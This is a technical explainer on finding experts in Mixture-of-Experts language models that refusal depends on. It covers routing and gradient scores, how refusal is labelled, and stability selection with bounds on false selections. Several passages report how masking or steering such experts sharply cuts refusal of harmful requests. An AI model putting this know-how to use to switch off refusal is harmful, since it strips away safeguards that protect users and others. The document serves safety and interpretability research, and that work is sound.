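# Finding safety-critical experts in Mixture-of-Experts language models, and testing whether the selection is stable

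## What is an expert, and when is it safety-critical?

A large language model processes text as a sequence of tokens (words or pieces of words), passing each one through a stack of layers. In the usual design, every layer contains a feed-forward network, a block of weights that handles each token separately, and every token goes through all of it. A Mixture-of-Experts (MoE) model replaces that network with several parallel ones, called experts, and saves computation by sending each token through only a few of them. *Mixtral of Experts* (Jiang, Sablayrolles and colleagues, 2024) describes Mixtral 8x7B, an open model that has 47 billion parameters and uses 13 billion of them for each token.

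Developers also train chat models to refuse harmful requests. It is easy to log which experts in an MoE model processed each token, so researchers can investigate whether refusal depends on particular experts. *SAFEX* (2025), a framework for finding such experts, reports that it does: switching off 12 of one model's 6,144 experts lowered its refusal rate by 22 percentage points. This result alone doesn't establish whether other prompts or another random seed would lead to the same 12 experts, or whether refusal depends on those 12 in particular.

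### One token through one layer

By the time a token reaches the experts it is a vector, 4,096 numbers long in Mixtral, which carries what the model has computed so far about the token and its context. Call it $x$. The router is a small network, in Mixtral a single matrix $W_g$ with one column per expert, and multiplying $x$ by that matrix gives every expert a score. Under top-k routing only the $k$ experts with the highest scores process the token. The layer's output is the weighted sum of what they produce:

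$$y = \sum_{i \in T} g_i \, E_i(x), \qquad g_i = \frac{e^{s_i}}{\sum_{j \in T} e^{s_j}}, \qquad s = x W_g$$

Here $s_i$ is the router score of expert $i$, $T$ is the set of the $k$ top-scoring experts, and $E_i(x)$ is the output of expert $i$. The fraction in the middle (a softmax) turns the scores into positive weights that add up to 1.

As an example, suppose a toy layer has four experts and $k = 2$, and a token has the vector $x = (1, 2)$. The columns of the router matrix are $(0, 1)$, $(1, 0)$, $(-0.5, 0.5)$ and $(1, -1)$.

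1. The scores are 2, 1, 0.5 and −1.
2. Experts 1 and 2 have the highest scores, so experts 3 and 4 do no work on this token.
3. The weights are $e^2/(e^2+e^1) \approx 0.73$ for expert 1 and 0.27 for expert 2.
4. If expert 1 outputs $(3, 0)$ and expert 2 outputs $(0, 4)$, the layer's output is about $(2.19, 1.08)$.

Implementations differ in when they apply the softmax. OLMoE, a fully open MoE model (Muennighoff, Soldaini and colleagues, 2024), applies it to all the experts before the router keeps the top $k$. In the toy layer, the two weights would then be 0.61 and 0.22, which no longer add up to 1.

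Now suppose expert 1 is unavailable. The router selects experts 2 and 3 instead, with weights of 0.62 and 0.38. Expert 2's weight more than doubles, and expert 3 had previously contributed nothing. Masking an expert (excluding it from the router's choice to measure what changes) therefore also changes how much the other experts contribute, and any measured effect reflects all of these changes together.

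The model then adds $y$ to the token's running representation, the residual stream, which also holds the output of attention and of all earlier layers. Information can travel along this stream without passing through a given layer's experts. Marbut, Wheeler and Olson (2026), in *Decomposing Refusal Steering in Mixture-of-Experts Models*, attribute part of the refusal signal they measured in three MoE models to this bypass. Even a good list of experts may therefore not account for all of a model's refusal behavior.

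Some models also have shared experts, which process every token regardless of routing. They are meant to learn common knowledge so that the routed experts can specialise. Developers disagree about whether this works. The *Hunyuan-A13B Technical Report* (2026), on a model with one shared and 64 routed experts in each layer, states that models without a shared expert tend to underperform. Muennighoff and colleagues found that a shared expert made their model slightly worse, and they point out that turning one of 32 routed experts into a shared one removes almost 90% of the possible expert combinations. Because a shared expert is active on every token in every prompt set, a method that looks for experts that are active more often on harmful prompts cannot find it, even if refusal depends on it heavily.

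### How many candidates there are

An expert is identified by its layer and its index within that layer, so expert 5 of layer 10 is unrelated to expert 5 of layer 11. The number of candidates is therefore the number of layers times the number of experts per layer. The figures below come from Jiang and colleagues, Muennighoff and colleagues, the Qwen Team's *Qwen3 Technical Report* (2025) and *SAFEX*. The last two columns are calculated from these figures.

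| Model | MoE layers | Routed experts per layer | Shared experts per layer | k | Routed experts in all | Average share of tokens per routed expert |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Mixtral-8x7B | 32 | 8 | 0 | 2 | 256 | 25% |
| OLMoE-1B-7B | 16 | 64 | 0 | 8 | 1,024 | 12.5% |
| Qwen1.5-MoE-A2.7B | 24 | 60 | 4 | 4 | 1,440 | 6.7% |
| DeepSeek-MoE-16B | 27 | 64 | 2 | 6 | 1,728 | 9.4% |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 48 | 128 | 0 | 8 | 6,144 | 6.25% |

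The more experts a statistical test examines, the more it will flag by chance. If no expert in a model had anything to do with harmfulness, a test with a 5% false positive rate would still flag about 13 experts in Mixtral and about 307 in Qwen3-30B-A3B.

Models with few experts pose a different problem. Marbut and colleagues count 176 million parameters in one Mixtral expert and 6.3 million in one OLMoE expert. Mixtral has only eight experts per layer, so each probably does many jobs, and masking one would probably affect much more than refusal. Even a clear selection may therefore reveal little about refusal itself.

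Training also discourages large differences in how often experts are used. Routers tend to send nearly all tokens to a few experts, so developers add a penalty for uneven assignment (a load balancing loss), which pushes each expert's share towards the average. Muennighoff and colleagues suspect that this penalty may limit specialisation, though they still found experts in OLMoE that are used more often for particular domains and vocabulary.

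### Refusal, and how to count it

A model refuses when it declines to do what the user asked, whether or not it explains why or offers something else. The refusal rate is the share of harmful requests that it declines. To measure it, researchers give the model a set of harmful requests and label each reply as a refusal or not.

A model's refusal rate depends partly on its instructions. Marbut and colleagues gave three models 100 harmful requests each, with and without a system prompt (standing instructions that precede the user's message). With no system prompt and no interference, Mixtral fully answered 46% of them; with a short instruction to refuse harmful requests, it answered 8%. OLMoE answered 64% without the instruction and 35% with it. When a model refuses so few requests, there is little refusal for any expert to be responsible for. The number of requests also limits what can be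 measured. With 100 requests and a true refusal rate of 90%, chance alone moves the measured rate by about 6 points either way (a 95% interval), so a drop of a few points cannot be distinguished from chance.

Each reply must also be labelled. A simple method checks whether the reply begins the way refusals usually do, but this mislabels replies that open with an apology and then comply. Alternatively, a second language model can read and judge each reply. Marbut and colleagues used GPT-4o with three labels: refusal, full response, and "non-response" for text that neither refuses nor answers, including gibberish. They also checked GPT-4o's labels against those of six human raters on about 750 replies and found 81.1% agreement.

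The judge counted almost as many refusals as the humans did, 218 against 216, because the 22 it missed nearly cancel the 24 it wrongly added. It was less accurate on non-responses. Of the 147 replies that the humans labelled non-responses, the judge labelled 56 as full responses and 18 as refusals. It also labelled 39 of the humans' 383 full responses as non-responses. The researchers attribute the confusion between full responses and non-responses to replies that had hit a length limit, because it is hard to tell how those would have continued. When they ran the judge three times on 1,200 replies, all three labels matched in 96 to 100% of cases. The judge's errors therefore mostly repeat, and running it again will not average them out.

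This matters because interventions on experts can make non-responses common. The unmodified models produced none, but after interventions the share ranged from zero to 59%. The highest share came from GPT-OSS 20B, an open model from OpenAI. One intervention cut its refusals from 100% of replies to 3%, but only 38% of replies were full responses, and the remaining 59% neither refused nor helped. Counting refusals alone would show a 97-point drop and miss the most common outcome. A drop in refusal rate should therefore be reported alongside the counts of full responses and non-responses. *SAFEX* reports refusal rates to a tenth of a percentage point but does not describe how it labelled the replies.

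### Three claims in one word

People call an expert "safety-critical" based on three different kinds of evidence: the model uses it more on harmful prompts than on harmless ones (association), its output reveals whether the prompt was harmful (encoding), or changing it changes whether the model refuses (cause). Only evidence of cause justifies the term, since "critical" means that something depends on the expert. But association is by far the easiest to measure because, as *Safety-Oriented Routing Analysis of Mixtral MoE Under Benign and Harmful Prompts* (2026) notes, routing is directly observable.

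Showing association requires two sets of prompts that differ in harmfulness and as little else as possible, plus a reason to think that the difference in expert use exceeds chance. Such prompts are hard to find because an expert may respond to wording rather than harmfulness. Jiang and colleagues found that Mixtral used its experts in nearly the same proportions for scientific papers in LaTeX, biology abstracts and philosophy, but tended to send the word "self" in Python code, or the indentation of a program, to the same experts each time. If most of the harmful prompts in a collection begin with "How do I" and most of the harmless ones don't, an expert that responds to that phrasing will look like a safety expert. The remedy is to use matched pairs, in which a harmful and a harmless prompt share topic and wording as far as possible.

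It is also easy to underestimate how much expert usage varies by chance, because neighbouring tokens tend to be routed to the same experts. In Mixtral's middle layers, 62 to 67% of neighbouring tokens share at least one expert, compared with 46% under random routing. Ten thousand tokens from a hundred prompts therefore carry less information than ten thousand independent observations, and a test that treats them as independent will produce too many significant experts.

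We can test whether an expert encodes harmfulness by training a probe, a simple classifier that tries to predict from the expert's output whether the prompt was harmful. If the probe succeeds on prompts outside its training data, the output contains that information. *SAFEX* runs this test on some of its experts and compares them with five others picked at random from nearby positions. This baseline is sensible but probably too weak. Every expert that processes a token in a given layer receives the same $x$, and if $x$ already separates harmful prompts from harmless ones, a probe can do well on an expert that only passes the information along. A probe on $x$ itself would show how much the expert adds. Even a perfect probe doesn't show whether any later part of the model uses the information.

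Showing that an expert has a causal effect on refusal requires changing only that expert and measuring how refusal changes. Because the router replaces masked experts with others, a drop in refusal is informative only when compared with the drop from masking the same number of other experts, ideally ones from the same layers that are used about as often. The model should still answer harmless requests sensibly after the change, and the test prompts should be different from those used to choose the experts.

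The evidence is mixed on how much an expert's association with a task differs from its causal effect. *What Gets Activated* (Hu, Li and colleagues, 2026) examined the two separately on ordinary tasks such as sentiment analysis and school mathematics. It identified "domain experts" by how often and how decisively the router chose them, and "driver experts" by how much the model's predictions changed when the router scores were perturbed. In DeepSeek-MoE, turning down the domain experts reduced accuracy on sentiment analysis from 60.8% to 55.6%, while turning down the drivers reduced it further, to 51.5%, as expected. In Mixtral, accuracy fell from 51.4% to 43.1% with the domain experts turned down and to 44.1% with the drivers turned down, so the experts chosen by activation mattered slightly more.

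For refusal, the link looks weaker. Marbut and colleagues ranked experts by how much more often the router chose them on harmful prompts, and compared this ranking with how well an intervention built from each expert's output suppressed refusal. Across nine combinations of model and system prompt, the rank correlation never exceeded 0.35 in absolute value, and experts with large routing differences beat randomly chosen ones in only one of three models. However, these interventions did not mask experts. Masking an expert might well affect refusal even if an intervention built from its output does little to suppress refusal.

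All three claims are about specific experts, so an unstable selection weakens each of them. Suppose a second researcher repeats the selection on another sample of prompts from the same source and gets a mostly different list. Then the association was largely a property of the first sample. The probe results still hold for the experts on the first list, but they don't distinguish those experts from the ones on the second list, whose outputs may reveal harmfulness equally well. Masking the first list did lower refusal, but that result no longer shows that refusal depends on these experts in particular. If masking the second list lowers refusal just as much, refusal is probably spread over a large pool of experts, and each selection picks out a handful of them. If it doesn't, the first result may have been due to chance. Either way, a developer who protects the experts on one list has no assurance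 about those on the other.

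## How are experts scored for their part in refusal?

Researchers score every expert in the model and keep the highest scorers. Most scores use only the router's choices. Others use gradients, which measure how much one quantity in the model would change if another changed slightly. The ranking depends on the type of score and on details that papers often mention only briefly, such as which tokens the score includes.

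### Scores based on routing

The simplest score is activation frequency, the share of tokens for which the router picks the expert. For a prompt set $D$ with $N_D$ tokens in all,

$$f_e(D) = \frac{1}{N_D} \sum_{t \in D} \mathbf{1}[e \in T_t]$$

where $T_t$ is the set of $k$ experts that the router picks for token $t$ in expert $e$'s layer, and the bracket equals 1 if $e$ is among them and 0 otherwise. *SAFEX* ranks experts by this frequency and keeps the top $N$. Its formula assumes that one expert per layer processes each token, although the models it studies use between two and eight. It also describes the counted tokens in two ways, once as everything the model reads and writes and once as the generated text only. Anyone repeating the selection has to guess on both points.

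Activation frequency measures how often an expert is used, and many frequently used experts are used often on all kinds of text. Siddiky, Zhu and Dong (2026), in *Frequency Is Not Sensitivity*, logged the routing of five MoE models on 500 harmful and 500 harmless prompts. Depending on the model, between four and seven of the ten experts used most on harmful prompts were also among the ten used most on harmless ones. A list based on raw frequency will therefore contain many experts that do general language work. Refusal may well depend on these experts, because they handle things like grammar, but the rest of the model's output depends on them too.

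Subtracting the frequency on harmless prompts removes these experts. The result is the difference score:

$$d_e = f_e(D_{\text{harmful}}) - f_e(D_{\text{harmless}})$$

Before this subtraction was applied to refusal, *Unveiling and Consulting Core Experts in Retrieval-Augmented MoE-based LLMs* (2024) used it to study models that answer from retrieved documents, also to exclude experts that are active in both conditions. The drawback is that an expert used equally on both kinds of prompt scores zero even if refusal depends on it. The score also favours heavily used experts, so one whose share of tokens rises from 40% to 45% outranks one whose share rises from 0% to 3%.

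Fayyaz, Modarressi and colleagues (2025), in *Steering MoE LLMs via Expert (De)Activation*, changed what is on either side of the subtraction. Their method, SteerMoE, which they presented at the ICLR conference in 2026, takes a harmful request and pairs it once with a refusal and once with a harmful answer. The researchers feed both texts to the model and count routing on the reply tokens only:

$$\Delta_e = \frac{A_e^{\text{refusal}}}{N^{\text{refusal}}} - \frac{A_e^{\text{answer}}}{N^{\text{answer}}}$$

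Here $A_e$ is the number of reply tokens for which the router picks expert $e$, and $N$ is the total number of reply tokens. They call this the risk difference. It is calculated like the difference score, but the request is the same on both sides, so a high value means that the model uses the expert more while refusing. They preferred it to an odds ratio because ratios become unstable when counts are small. A change from 1 activation to 50 may be noise, yet it gives a much larger ratio than a change from 10,000 to 50,000, which is probably real.

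SteerMoE takes its refusals from a fixed list of 12 sentences, several of which begin with an apology. In Qwen3-30B-A3B, the token "Sorry" activates 45 of the 50 experts most strongly linked to refusal. These experts may help produce refusals, or they may just process apologies. Testing harmless apologies, such as "Sorry I'm late", would help to tell which. The refusals are also only one sentence long, while answers can run to paragraphs, so an expert that is active at the start of any reply may look like a refusal expert.

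A further option is to correlate an expert's use with the harm label, prompt by prompt. Kompella and Mahajan (2026), in *Decided Upstream, Written Late*, did this in Sarvam-30B, a model for English and Indian languages with 128 routed experts in each of 18 MoE layers. They recorded how much each prompt used each expert, and ranked experts by the absolute value of the Pearson correlation with the label (1 for harmful, 0 for harmless). With equal numbers of harmful and harmless prompts, this simplifies to

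$$|r_e| = \frac{|\bar{u}_e^{\text{harmful}} - \bar{u}_e^{\text{harmless}}|}{2\sigma_e}$$

where $\bar{u}_e$ is the expert's average use per prompt and $\sigma_e$ is the standard deviation of its use across all prompts. The correlation is therefore a difference score divided by how much the expert's use varies. It favours consistency over volume, and a rarely used expert can come first. Taking the absolute value means that experts used less on harmful prompts can rank highly too. Kompella and Mahajan used matched pairs, but a plain correlation ignores which prompts belong together. Correlating the differences within pairs would remove much of the variation due to topic.

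### The same four experts under three scores

Suppose a model reads four harmful and four harmless prompts of 100 tokens each. The invented figures below show how many tokens of each prompt the router sends to each of four experts in one large layer. Ranks are in brackets.

| Expert | Tokens per harmful prompt | Tokens per harmless prompt | Activation frequency, harmful | Difference score, points | Absolute correlation |
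| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A | 62, 58, 64, 56 | 61, 57, 63, 55 | 60% (1) | +1 (3) | 0.16 (4) |
| B | 70, 10, 10, 10 | 10, 10, 10, 10 | 25% (2) | +15 (1) | 0.38 (3) |
| C | 3, 4, 3, 2 | 0, 0, 0, 0 | 3% (4) | +3 (2) | 0.95 (1) |
| D | 15, 20, 20, 25 | 25, 30, 30, 35 | 20% (3) | −10 (4) | 0.82 (2) |

Expert A is often active on every prompt and ranks first by activation frequency alone. Expert B has the highest difference score because of a single prompt. Without that prompt its score would be zero, so B most likely responds to something specific to that text. Repeating the selection on subsamples of the prompts would reveal this. Expert D rises from last to second when the sign is ignored, and it would also rank second if we ordered the difference scores by absolute value, as Fayyaz and colleagues do.

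The router rarely uses expert C, and never on a harmless prompt, so C's odds ratio is infinite. But C was active on only 12 tokens, so this could be chance. If an expert is active on exactly four of eight prompts, the chance that all four are the harmful ones is 1 in 70. If all 6,144 experts in Qwen3-30B-A3B were active on four of the eight prompts, about 88 would match C's pattern by chance. Real studies use hundreds of prompts, which makes perfect separation much less likely to be an accident, though rare experts are still the hardest to judge.

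### Which tokens count

Routing on the prompt can reflect whether the model has recognised a harmful request, while routing on the reply can also reflect the writing of a refusal. Kompella and Mahajan found that recognising harm and refusing are fairly separate in Sarvam-30B. The model represents harmfulness most clearly in its middle layers, whereas the change that accompanies refusal is largest in the last layers and points in an almost unrelated direction (the cosine between the two never exceeds 0.10 in absolute value). A score computed on prompt tokens may therefore find experts that detect harm but miss those that produce the refusal. Marbut and colleagues suggest this as one reason their difference scores, which they computed on prompts, predicted so little.

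Reply tokens bring a different problem, because refusals and compliant replies differ in wording as well as intent. Refusal may also affect routing less than one would expect. In *RARE*, Zhang, Ouyang and colleagues (2026) fed three MoE models the same harmful request followed by either a refusal or a compliant reply. The two replies used more similar experts than refusals to two different requests did, so topic affected routing more than the decision to refuse. This does not rule out SteerMoE's results, since a few experts can change a lot while overall routing barely changes.

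Topic also affects routing for prompt tokens. In the same work, matched harmful and harmless prompts had a routing divergence of 0.10 (where 0 means identical routing), compared with 0.23 to 0.24 for randomly paired ones. Siddiky and colleagues took their harmful prompts from one public collection and their harmless prompts from another, without matching them, so their difference scores may partly reflect how the two collections phrase things.

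Marbut and colleagues counted only the last five tokens of each prompt. In many chat formats, the last tokens are fixed markers that close the user's turn and open the model's. Since these markers are the same in every prompt, any difference in routing must come from what the model computed about the preceding text, which partly removes the vocabulary problem. But the sample is small, because five tokens from each of 200 prompts make only 1,000 tokens per set. If the router ranks an expert first for 1 token in 32, chance alone can produce a difference of about 1.5 percentage points between the two sets (a 95% interval), and more if tokens from the same prompt tend to go to the same experts.

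Prompts also differ in length. Suppose the router picks an expert for 5 tokens of a 10-token prompt and for none of a 90-token prompt. Pooling all the tokens, as Fayyaz and colleagues do, gives a frequency of 5%. Averaging the two prompts' frequencies gives 25%. Siddiky and colleagues divide each expert's count in a prompt by the total count for its layer, then average across prompts, so a few long prompts cannot dominate their scores.

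### Top choice or all chosen experts

The formulas above count an expert whenever it is among the $k$ chosen. Marbut and colleagues instead counted only the router's highest-ranked expert for each token (top-1), then checked how much this leaves out. In GPT-OSS 20B, which routes each token to 4 of 32 experts per layer, it leaves out most of the chosen experts' weight, because the top expert's weight is only 1.1 times that of the fourth. The four together hold 15% of the routing probability on average, compared with 12.5% if the router weighted all experts equally.

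The four weights run from roughly 26% down to 24% when rescaled to add up to 1. A top-1 count credits one expert with the whole token and ignores the other three, which carry about three quarters of the weight. A ratio of 1.1 corresponds to a gap of about 0.1 in router score, so a tiny change in the token's vector can swap first and fourth place. The top-1 count would then move to another expert, even though the same four experts would process the token with nearly the same weights and the layer's output would hardly change. An expert could therefore have a large top-1 difference score without contributing noticeably more on harmful prompts. Marbut and colleagues also ran this model in 4-bit precision, which rounds its parameters coarsely and may reorder some near-ties.

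They also calculated the entropy of the difference scores, which is low when a few experts account for most of the difference and high when many do. In GPT-OSS 20B, entropy rose by an average of 38% across three system prompt settings (range 26% to 55%) when they counted all four experts chosen for each token instead of only the top one. The safety experts therefore look much less like a distinct handful. By the same calculation, entropy rose by about 44% in OLMoE and hardly changed in Mixtral, where it was already high. Part of the rise is probably arithmetic, because counting four experts per token spreads the same tokens over more experts. Top-1 scores still carry some information in GPT-OSS 20B, the only model in which they beat random selection.

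How much information a top-1 count loses depends on the model. *Do Domain-specific Experts exist in MoE-based LLMs?* (2026) cites an earlier analysis, MoE Lens, which found that the top-weighted expert's output closely approximated the combined output of all the chosen experts. A top-1 count would lose little in such a model, but it is likely to lose more in models that use many experts at once. According to *Routes of Reasoning* (2026), Qwen3.6-35B-A3B has 256 routed experts per layer and sends each token to eight of them plus one shared expert, so a top-1 count covers one of the nine experts that process each token in a layer.

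An alternative is to add up router weights instead of counting choices:

$$w_e(D) = \frac{1}{N_D} \sum_{t \in D} g_{t,e}$$

where $g_{t,e}$ is the expert's weight for token $t$, or zero if the router did not pick it. *RASET* (2026) tested a score of this kind, which accumulates routing activation on harmful prompts. In the toy layer described earlier, where the two chosen experts had weights of 0.73 and 0.27, a count treats them as equal and a weighted score does not. In GPT-OSS 20B the distinction would matter little, because the four weights are almost the same. Both scores give zero to an expert that always comes fifth when the router picks four. Averaging the router's probabilities before the cut would include it, though that gives credit to an expert that did no work.

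### One ranking or one per layer

Fayyaz and colleagues rank all of a model's experts together, while Kompella and Mahajan take the top ten in each layer. With a single ranking, most of the selected experts can come from layers with large differences, which in SteerMoE are mostly the middle layers. Ranking by layer selects ten experts from every layer, even if none in that layer respond to harm. In Sarvam-30B, this selects 180 of the 2,304 routed experts.

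A single ranking also assumes that a given score means the same thing in every layer. This is reasonable for activation frequencies, which have the same average in every layer, but riskier for gradients, which can be larger in some layers for reasons unrelated to refusal. Siddiky and colleagues selected equal numbers of experts with each type of score and compared their positions. On a scale from 0% for the first MoE layer to 100% for the last, the experts chosen by gradient averaged 68%, and those chosen by difference score averaged 51%.

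### What routing cannot reveal

Because shared experts process every token, their difference score and risk difference are always zero, and the correlation is undefined. Siddiky and colleagues leave them out of their rankings. This omission may be serious, because Kompella and Mahajan found with a gradient method that the shared expert in Sarvam-30B's last layer is one of the components that push the model towards refusing.

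Routing scores also don't measure what an expert does with a token, because the router computes them from the vector $x$ before any expert runs. Expert A in the invented table handles about 60% of tokens on both kinds of prompt, but its output on harmful prompts could still differ completely from its output on harmless ones. If further training changed only the weights inside expert A, so that it no longer contributed to refusal, every routing score for A would stay the same on the same text. Zhang and colleagues similarly conclude from their experiments that the model can express different behaviours while sending tokens to largely the same experts.

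### Scores based on gradients

Gradient-times-activation attribution uses the expert's output as well as the routing. Let $R$ be the model's score for a token that begins a refusal, such as "Sorry". For one token passing through one layer, the attribution of expert $e$ is

$$a_e = \nabla_y R \cdot g_e E_e(x)$$

where $\nabla_y R$ lists how fast $R$ changes with each number in the layer's output $y$. The product estimates how much $R$ would fall if the expert's contribution vanished and everything else stayed the same. The formula works for shared experts too, and for attention.

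In the toy layer, expert 1 contributes $(2.19, 0)$ to the output and expert 2 contributes $(0, 1.08)$. If the gradient is $(0.5, 1)$, their attributions are 1.10 and 1.08, so the two matter about equally for $R$ even though expert 1 has nearly three times the router weight of expert 2.

Kompella and Mahajan applied this gradient method to replies in which Sarvam-30B refused. In the last layer, the MoE block had an attribution of +9.5 and attention had −8.9. Attributions in all other layers were close to zero. They also tried direct logit attribution, which treats each block's output as if it skipped the later layers and went straight to the model's final output. This gave the same signs in the last layer, but it gave the MoE block in the layer before it −3.0, where the gradient method gave a value close to zero. In Qwen3-30B-A3B, the direct method showed almost no effect from attention, while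 the gradient method showed an attention effect as large as that of the strongest MoE block and opposite in sign.

An attribution is a linear estimate that does not account for how the router responds to masking. When expert 1 is masked, the toy router picks expert 3 and raises expert 2's weight to 0.62. Expert 2 alone then adds 2.49 to $R$, more than the 2.17 that experts 1 and 2 added together. Unless expert 3 lowers $R$ substantially, masking expert 1 makes refusal more likely, even though expert 1's attribution was positive.

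The gradient with respect to the expert's router score takes part of this into account. For an expert that the router has picked, the chain rule gives

$$\frac{\partial R}{\partial s_e} = g_e \, \nabla_y R \cdot \big(E_e(x) - y\big)$$

This gradient compares the expert's output with the layer's current mixture, because raising one expert's weight lowers the others. For expert 1 in the toy layer, it is about −0.49, which correctly indicates that relying more on expert 1 would lower $R$. It still provides no information about expert 3, because it covers only small changes that don't affect which experts the router selects.

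Siddiky and colleagues use a related score, router-gradient sensitivity:

$$G_e = \frac{1}{d} \sum_{j=1}^{d} \left| \frac{\partial \mathcal{L}}{\partial W_{j,e}} \right|$$

where $W_{j,e}$ are the $d$ router weights that produce expert $e$'s score. They average it over harmful prompts and subtract the average over harmless ones. The quantity $\mathcal{L}$ is the model's error in predicting the next token of the prompt itself, so refusal does not enter the calculation at all, as they point out. The absolute value also discards the direction of the effect. Even so, masking the experts with the highest scores lowered refusal more than masking those with the highest difference scores in nearly all their comparisons. Why this should work is unclear. An expert that is important for reading harmful text may also be important for refusing it, but the score does not establish this.

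*RASET* reports the opposite ordering for a gradient that does involve refusal. It feeds the model refusal text, measures how sensitive the prediction of that text is to each router score, and finds this measure less reliable than a contrast in routing. It suggests that the gradient picks out experts responsible for the stock phrases of refusals or for general writing quality. The two results are hard to compare because *RASET* retrained the selected experts, while Siddiky and colleagues masked them. Retraining an expert could easily make the model comply even if masking that expert would not stop it from refusing.

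## What does stability selection do, and what does it guarantee?

Each of these scores ranks the experts using one set of prompts, and the ranking alone doesn't show which of the top experts would stay there if the prompts were slightly different. Statisticians face the same problem when they look for a few relevant variables among thousands, such as the genes that affect a trait. *Stability Selection* (Meinshausen and Bühlmann, 2009) proposes repeating the selection on many random halves of the data and keeping the variables that are selected often enough. The method works with any selector, meaning a rule that turns a dataset into a list of variables. For experts, the selector could be "rank all experts by difference score and keep the top 200".

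### The procedure

1. Draw half of the prompts at random, without replacement.
2. Score every expert on this half-sample and select the top $q$.
3. Repeat with new random halves. Meinshausen and Bühlmann consider 100 repetitions sufficient in practice.
4. For each expert, calculate the selection probability, which is the share of half-samples in which the selector picked it.
5. Keep the experts whose selection probability is at least $\pi$, a threshold fixed in advance. Meinshausen and Bühlmann suggest a value between 0.6 and 0.9 and report that the choice makes little difference.

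Researchers should draw whole prompts, or matched pairs if the prompts come in pairs. Drawing tokens would put parts of the same prompt in both halves, which would make the halves agree more than they should. The repetitions take little compute for routing scores, because researchers can log each prompt's routing once and recombine the stored counts.

Stability selection can exclude an expert like B in the invented table, whose high difference score comes from a single harmful prompt. That prompt appears in half of the half-samples, and B ranks first in exactly those half-samples. Its selection probability for first place is therefore 50%, which is below every threshold in the suggested range.

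Meinshausen and Bühlmann tried stability selection on 115 bacterial samples with measurements for 4,088 genes. They shuffled the values of all but six genes across the samples, which turned the shuffled genes into noise. The usual approach, a regression tuned to predict held-out data, selected 14 of the shuffled genes. With stability selection, the first four genes selected were all among the six unshuffled ones.

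The improvement for experts is likely to be smaller. That regression was the Lasso, which fits all variables jointly and drops most of them, and small changes in the data can alter which ones it drops. The scores in the previous section are computed separately for each expert. Meinshausen and Bühlmann saw no gain on data where the variables were nearly uncorrelated, and they don't expect one when variables are evaluated one at a time. The final list of experts may therefore be much like the list from a single ranking on all the prompts. The procedure still adds selection probabilities, which separate experts that make the list almost every time from experts that make it only because of a few prompts.

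### The bound on false selections

Stability selection also comes with a limit on how many noise variables it lets through:

$$E(V) \le \frac{q^2}{(2\pi - 1)\,p}$$

- $V$ is the number of false selections, here the number of noise experts in the final list. For a difference score, a noise expert is one that the model uses equally often on harmful and harmless prompts in the long run.
- $E(V)$ is the average of $V$ over many repetitions of the whole study, each with new prompts from the same source.
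- $q$ is the average number of experts selected per half-sample.
- $\pi$ is the threshold, which must be above 0.5.
- $p$ is the number of candidates.

The table gives the bound for the 6,144 routed experts of Qwen3-30B-A3B at three illustrative values of $q$, which are not taken from any study.

| Experts selected per half-sample ($q$) | π = 0.6 | π = 0.75 | π = 0.9 | π = 1 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
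| 15 | 0.18 | 0.07 | 0.05 | 0.04 |
| 60 | 2.9 | 1.2 | 0.7 | 0.6 |
| 200 | 32.6 | 13.0 | 8.1 | 6.5 |

Once the threshold $\pi$ is high, the bound depends much more on $q$ than on $\pi$. Doubling $q$ quadruples the bound, whereas raising $\pi$ from 0.9 to 1 lowers it by only a fifth.

Whether a bound of 8.1 false selections is acceptable depends on how many experts pass. The selection probabilities add up to $q$, so with $q = 200$ and $\pi = 0.9$ at most 222 experts can pass. About eight false selections matter little if 150 experts pass, but if only 12 pass, the bound allows most of them to be false. Selecting only 15 experts per half-sample keeps the chance of any false selection below 5%, but then at most 16 can pass, and an expert that reliably ranks 100th cannot be one of them.

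The bound requires the prompts to be independent draws from one source, and it rests on two further assumptions. The first is that the noise variables are exchangeable, meaning that swapping their labels would not change the probability of any pattern of selections among them. Hofner, Boccuto and Göker (2014), in *Controlling false discoveries in high-dimensional situations*, explain that in practice this means every noise variable has the same selection probability. The second is that the selector is no worse than guessing, meaning that the ratio of relevant to noise variables among those it selects is, on average, at least as high as among all the candidates.

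The proof is short, and it shows where each assumption comes in. With $q = 200$ and $\pi = 0.9$ it goes as follows.

1. A selector no worse than guessing picks the average noise expert with probability at most 200/6,144, or 3.3%. By exchangeability, this limit applies to every noise expert.
2. Split the prompts into two halves that share none. The halves are independent, so the chance that both lead to the same noise expert is at most 3.3% squared, about 0.11%.
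3. To be selected in 90% of half-samples, an expert must be selected in both halves of at least 80% of such splits. If it missed one half in more than 20% of splits, it would miss more than 10% of the half-samples.
4. A quantity that is never negative and averages 0.11% can reach 80% with probability at most 0.11/80, about 0.13% (Markov's inequality). Over 6,144 experts, this adds up to 8.1.

Step 2 is also why the subsamples must be halves. Two samples that each contain 80% of the prompts have to overlap, so they aren't independent. Hofner and colleagues stress that the subsample size should not be tuned and that larger subsamples would need a different bound. *Extensions of stability selection using subsamples of observations and covariates* (Beinrucker, Dogan and Blanchard, 2014) derives a bound that allows smaller subsamples, with the data split into any number of equal parts.

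### Complementary pairs

Shah and Samworth (2011), in *Variable selection with error control*, changed how the half-samples are drawn and removed both assumptions about the variables and the selector. They repeatedly split the data at random into two halves and run the selector on both. They recommend 50 of these complementary pairs, which give 100 half-samples. Where the data fall into classes, they also keep the class proportions the same in every half-sample. When selecting experts, this means keeping the ratio of harmful to harmless prompts constant.

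Without the assumptions, it is no longer possible to limit the number of noise variables. Shah and Samworth instead limit the number of variables that reach the final list despite a low selection probability. Here the selection probability of an expert is the chance that the selector would pick it on a fresh set of prompts, half the size of the original and from the same source. Call it low if it is at most $\theta$, and let $L$ be the number of low-probability experts in the final list. Then

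$$E(L) \le \frac{\theta}{2\pi - 1}\, q_\theta$$

where $q_\theta$ is the average number of low-probability experts that the selector picks from a single half-sample. This number is unknown but cannot exceed $q$. Shah and Samworth suggest $\theta = q/p$, the average selection probability, and with that choice the bound can be no larger than the original one. With 6,144 experts, $q = 200$ and $\pi = 0.9$, the list contains on average at most 8.1 experts that a fresh half-sized set would select no more than 3.3% of the time.

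This guarantee is modest because it doesn't count an expert as an error if it would be selected 10% of the time on fresh prompts, which is hardly stable. Raising $\theta$ to 10% would count that expert as an error, but it would also increase the bound to 25. Shah and Samworth also derived a limit on how many high-probability variables the procedure misses, but it only applies to thresholds below 0.5, so a study with a threshold of 0.9 has no guarantee about the experts it left out.

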